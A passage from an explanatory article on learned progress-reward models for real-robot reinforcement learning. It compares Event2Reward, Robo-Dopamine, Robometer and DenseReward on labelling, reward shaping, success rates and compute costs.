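The operator's pace also affects a progress estimate based on elapsed time. If a person spends 10 of 14 seconds lining up a plug, alignment counts for 71% of the task. In *Robo-Dopamine*, people mark the key moments of each recording, and every stretch between two marks counts equally. If alignment is one of four stretches, it counts for 25% of the task however long it takes.

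The worst errors come from attempts that go wrong. Suppose a robot inserts a plug after 20 seconds, but gets stuck and drops the plug on the way:

| Time | Situation | Time label | Actual progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Plug reaches the rim and sticks | 0.30 | Starting point for comparison |
| 10 s | Plug still stuck | 0.50 | Same as at 6 s |
| 13 s | Plug has fallen onto the table | 0.65 | Lower than at 10 s |
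| 18 s | Plug back at the rim | 0.90 | Same as at 6 s |

A model that learned these labels would reward the robot for pushing against the rim and for dropping the plug. Training only on clean demonstrations avoids the false labels, but then the training data has no examples of progress falling, and the model may keep raising its score when a half-trained policy makes a mistake.

Liang and colleagues therefore also play parts of their videos backwards, with falling progress labels. This teaches the model that progress can be undone, but a reversed grasp shows the fingers opening and leaving the part where it was, not the part slipping out in mid-air. Nie and colleagues point out that such edits cannot add failures that the original demonstration did not contain.

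### Labels from events

Nie and colleagues used real robot mistakes for Event2Reward. When a robot drops a plug, it is hard to say how much of the task is done, but clearly less is done than before the drop. The team collected about 100,000 recordings of real robots and kept 72,592, nearly two thirds of which were failures. A language model marked the events in each recording, and people annotated every retained recording without seeing the model's answers. On the 8,146 recordings from one source, the model and the annotators agreed on the main type of event 88% of the time, and reviewers examined the disagreements.

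Each type of event limits the scores that the model should give:

| Event | Score that training asks for |
|---|---|
| Stall | Within 0.02 of the score when the stall began |
| Loss, then recovery | Normally at least 0.1 below the scores before the loss and after the recovery |
| No further progress | No higher than at the last advance |
| Loss without recovery | At least 0.1 below the score before the loss |

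The training loss is the square of the amount by which a score goes past its limit. If the model gives 0.50 before a drop and 0.55 after the recovery, the frames in between should score 0.40 or less. A score of 0.45 there adds 0.0025 to the loss, and 0.65 adds 0.0625. Recordings with events get no time labels, so the overall scale from 0 to 1 comes from the time labels on successful recordings without events.

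The model first learns from time labels on about 20,000 hours of video, three quarters of which shows people. It then learns from a mixture that includes the annotated recordings. Finally, the team adapts it to a new task with five successful and five flawed attempts. A person took about one minute per task to mark the events in the flawed attempts.

### Thirty minutes on a real robot

Nie and colleagues tested the rewards on six tasks. For three of them, they used SERL to train a robot to insert a plug, a memory module with a tolerance of about 2 mm, and an Ethernet connector that it first had to pick up. For the other three, they used DSRL to steer a pretrained policy to stack bowls, press three buttons in order, and put vegetables on a plate.

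The robot got the same help with policy training under every reward. Each insertion run started with 20 demonstrations and ten human-assisted attempts. After that, the operator could stop a dangerous movement but never corrected the robot. A person judged success, so the sparse part of the reward did not depend on the model being tested. Training lasted 30 minutes, including the assisted attempts, resets and the time to compute rewards.

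| Reward | Three insertion tasks | Three other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse only | About 23% | About 67% |
| Robometer added | 37.8% | 81.7% |
| Event2Reward added | 60.0% | 90.0% |

The team trained three policies per task with each reward and tested each policy 20 times, so every figure in the table covers nine policies and 180 trials. On the insertion tasks, policies trained with Event2Reward succeeded about 108 times and those trained with the sparse reward about 42 times. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap. The gap between 81.7% and 90.0% is only 15 trials, and differences between training runs could account for it. Robo-Dopamine, the fourth reward tested, had a lower average success rate than Robometer in both groups.

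This is among the best evidence that a dense reward speeds up learning on a real robot that already has demonstrations. But a 30-minute budget doesn't show how reliable each policy would become with more training, and 60% is far below the 100% that SERL and HIL-SERL have reached on other tasks with sparse rewards.

Another experiment suggests that the robot can learn the task with the sparse reward, but more slowly. The team measured the training time until the robot inserted the plug in ten consecutive attempts. This took 15 minutes with Event2Reward and about 45 minutes with the sparse reward, which is longer than the 30-minute budget. The threefold difference is rough because there was only one run per reward. Luck can also affect when a run reaches ten successes in a row. A policy that succeeds 80% of the time has an 11% chance of succeeding in any given ten attempts, and a run contains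 many such stretches.

The comparison also leaves out the work of adapting the reward model, which required recording ten extra attempts per task. The sparse-reward policy could have used the successful attempts as demonstrations, but the buffer already held 20, and five more would probably not have closed a gap of 37 percentage points.

### Which labels helped

In simulation, Nie and colleagues trained versions of the model with different labels and used each to shape the reward on four long tasks. They repeated each run five times and measured the average success rate over the whole training run, which is higher when learning is faster. They also measured the difference between the highest and lowest scores within an attempt.

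| Labels | Average success during training (simulated) | Spread of scores |
|---|---|---|
| No model, sparse reward only | 14.9% | |
| Time | 19.6% | 0.59 |
| Time and preferences | 19.4% | 0.57 |
| Events | 8.3% | 0.002 |
| Time and events | 36.7% | 0.51 |

The scores from the model trained on events alone all fell between about 0.001 and 0.005. With $\beta = 1$, a complete attempt therefore earned a few thousandths in shaping, compared with 1 for success. This reward is practically sparse. The gap between 8.3% and 14.9% is within the variation between runs. A larger $\beta$ would amplify both the scores and any errors in them.

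Liang and colleagues use preferences, which are comparisons of two whole attempts, such as a success and a failure, to learn from failed recordings that have no progress labels. In this test, the model picked the successful attempt 95% of the time, but its shaping rewards were no more useful than those from time labels alone. Shaping depends on how the score changes from moment to moment, and a model can rank whole attempts correctly without locating the moment when something went wrong.

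Even the version trained on both time and event labels was far from accurate. After a loss that the robot never recovered from, this version scored later frames below the frame before the loss only 54% of the time, when chance would be about 50%. The version trained only on event labels did so 59% of the time. The version trained only on time labels did so 42% of the time, as one would expect from a model that has learned that scores rise. These tests used an older base model than the full Event2Reward, which may do better.

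The large annotated collection may matter less than a few recordings of the task itself. On ten other simulated tasks, skipping the second training stage lowered final success only from 72% to 70%, and the effect on learning speed was too small to distinguish from chance. Both versions had learned from events in recordings of the target tasks.

### Where progress rewards did no better

In a larger simulated test, Nie and colleagues compared the models on 40 tasks from LIBERO, a collection of household tasks for a robot arm. These are success rates at the end of a fixed amount of practice:

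| Reward (simulated) | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse only | 36.8% | 47.4% | 66.4% | 26.8% |
| Robo-Dopamine added | 36.7% | 57.6% | 64.0% | 31.7% |
| Robometer added | 34.0% | 60.6% | 56.4% | 40.9% |
| Event2Reward added | 46.9% | 72.2% | 76.3% | 54.6% |

Two of the three models did no better than the sparse reward on the Spatial and Goal tasks, and Robometer did clearly worse on Goal. The test may understate Robometer's performance, because Nie and colleagues adapted it themselves and used its score as a potential, whereas Liang and colleagues add the score directly to a penalty of −1 per step.

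Liang and colleagues report better results. On two simulated tasks, policies learned two to four times faster with rewards from a version of Robometer trained only on simulated data than with the sparse reward. They chose tasks on which the sparse reward eventually reached nearly 100% success, so the advantage was again speed. They also trained policies for a real low-cost arm from recordings that mixed good and poor demonstrations. Robometer's rewards led to an average success rate 2.4 times that of the best alternative, while RoboReward, which scores progress only from 1 to 5, did about as well as the sparse reward.

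Robo-Dopamine reports similar final success rates in simulation, 81.0% with its learned reward and 79.9% with a sparse reward, though the robot needed fewer attempts to learn with the learned reward. On eight real tasks the gap was much larger, 95.2% against 68.0%. The sparse-reward system in the real tasks was ConRFT, a separate published method, so the learning algorithm may explain part of that gap.

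*DenseReward* uses a simulator to generate examples of failure. A program disables collision avoidance, shifts the grasp or shakes the arm in transit, and the label drops when the robot hits something or loses the object. On a real arm trained with DSRL, success rose from 6 to 8 out of 10 at stacking cups and from 4 to 7 out of 10 at putting a ball in a basket when the model's score was added to the sparse reward. Even with both tasks combined, the increase from 10 to 15 successes out of 20 could be due to chance. In simulation, adding the score sometimes gave better results than the sparse reward alone and sometimes only comparable ones.

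The labels may also transfer poorly to real video. The model's average error was 0.08 on scenes from the simulator that produced its failures and 0.26 on DROID, a collection of real recordings. If true progress were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always answering 0.5 would give an average error of 0.25.

### When the shaping guarantee survives

A frozen model can be wrong without changing the best policy, because the shaping terms cancel whatever scores it gives. If it gives a score of 0.9 to a plug lying beside the socket, the robot wastes practice, but failure does not become more rewarding than success.

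Freezing the model is therefore one condition, and handling the end of an episode correctly is another. Nie and colleagues set the potential to zero when an episode ends. In simulation they also did this at time limits and left the next state's value out of the critic's target, so the shaping reward and the critic both treated a time limit as the end of the episode. The proof in *Robo-Dopamine* assumes that an attempt continues forever, so a program with finite episodes needs the same correction.

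The shaping term also has to include the discount factor. *Robo-Dopamine* reports a rare hardware test of shaping theory, in which removing the theoretically correct shaping cut average success on three real tasks from 85.0% to 41.3%. The robots reached states that looked nearly finished and stayed there, as expected in theory when the reward is based on the undiscounted change in score.

The guarantee covers only the shaping term. *Robo-Dopamine* also uses its model to determine success, giving the sparse reward once estimated progress reaches 0.95. If the model estimates progress at 0.96 when the plug is beside the socket, the robot receives the full reward for a failure. In the Event2Reward experiments, a person labels success, which avoids this problem but requires someone to watch every attempt. *DenseReward* and Robometer's own training recipe add the progress score itself to the reward,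 rather than the change in score, so the guarantee does not apply to them even when the model is frozen.

These models look at several past frames, so a plug at the rim might score 0.8 after a smooth approach and 0.6 after a drop and recovery. The intermediate scores still cancel over each attempt if the program computes every score once and uses it in both neighbouring rewards. But a critic given only the current image has no way to determine which score to subtract. If one action is more common after drops and another after smooth approaches, their estimated values can differ for reasons unrelated to the actions.

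A frozen reward model keeps its errors throughout training. *Human-Guided Online Reward Adaptation for Real-Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhou, Ao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps the large pretrained network fixed but uses human interventions during training to make small corrections to the reward it produces. On six real tasks, this reduced human effort by 28.0% against strong baselines and reduced the loss of performance under changed conditions by 47.6%. These figures measure effort and robustness, so they do not show how much of the gain a dense reward would bring without the interventions.

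If the model used as a potential keeps changing, the stored shaping terms also have to be recomputed for every batch, which is quick with a distance formula but slow with a model that has billions of parameters. For example, if each score takes 0.05 seconds and the program computes them one by one, the 512 scores needed for a batch of 256 transitions take about 26 seconds per update.

### What the model costs and what it cannot see

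Most labs would download a trained model rather than train their own. Training the larger version of Robo-Dopamine took 128 high-end GPUs about 14 days, or roughly 43,000 GPU-hours. Training Robometer took four GPUs about two days, or roughly 190 GPU-hours.

Adapting the model to a task takes much less data. Robo-Dopamine does this with one demonstration, and skipping the step lowered success on the three real tasks from 85.0% to 63.2%. The unadapted model sometimes rewarded bad actions and penalised good ones.

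The robot also needs a score for every stored step or group of steps. With DSRL, Nie and colleagues grouped 25 steps into one action, so an 800-step attempt needed 33 scores, which would take about 3 seconds at 0.1 seconds each. A 190-step insertion attempt, scored at every step, would need 191 scores and take about 19 seconds. The team computed the insertion scores while the robot reset, so the arm did not have to wait for them during an attempt.

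A policy in training will visit states that the progress model never saw, and falsely high scores there can attract the policy. *Robo-Dopamine* proposes an optional check that estimates progress twice, once by comparing the current images with the start and once by comparing them with the goal. The two estimates tend to agree in familiar states and diverge in unfamiliar ones. The check measures the gap between them relative to their average and gives the estimates less weight as the gap grows. With the sensitivity set to 1 for illustration, estimates of 0.48 and 0.52 get a weight of 0.99, while 0.2 and 0.8 get 0.24, so the stored progress barely changes. The check cannot catch an error that both estimates share.

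Some information is missing from the images. Liang and colleagues note that their model cannot detect contact force or the firmness of a grasp until the effect becomes visible. Small distances are also hard to judge. Event2Reward works with images 224 pixels wide, so if an image covers 22 cm of the scene, the last millimetre of an insertion spans about one pixel, and a hand can block the view of it.

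The main experiments with these four models compare them with sparse rewards and with one another, but not with a good hand-written reward. They therefore show that learned progress can replace the work of designing a formula, but not that it guides a robot as well as a good formula would. When a robot holds a plug firmly in front of a fixed socket, its joint angles already give the plug's depth to a fraction of a millimetre, and an engineer can easily use that depth as a potential. The case for a learned estimate is stronger for putting vegetables on a plate, where positions are hard to measure but camera images clearly show what remains to be done.
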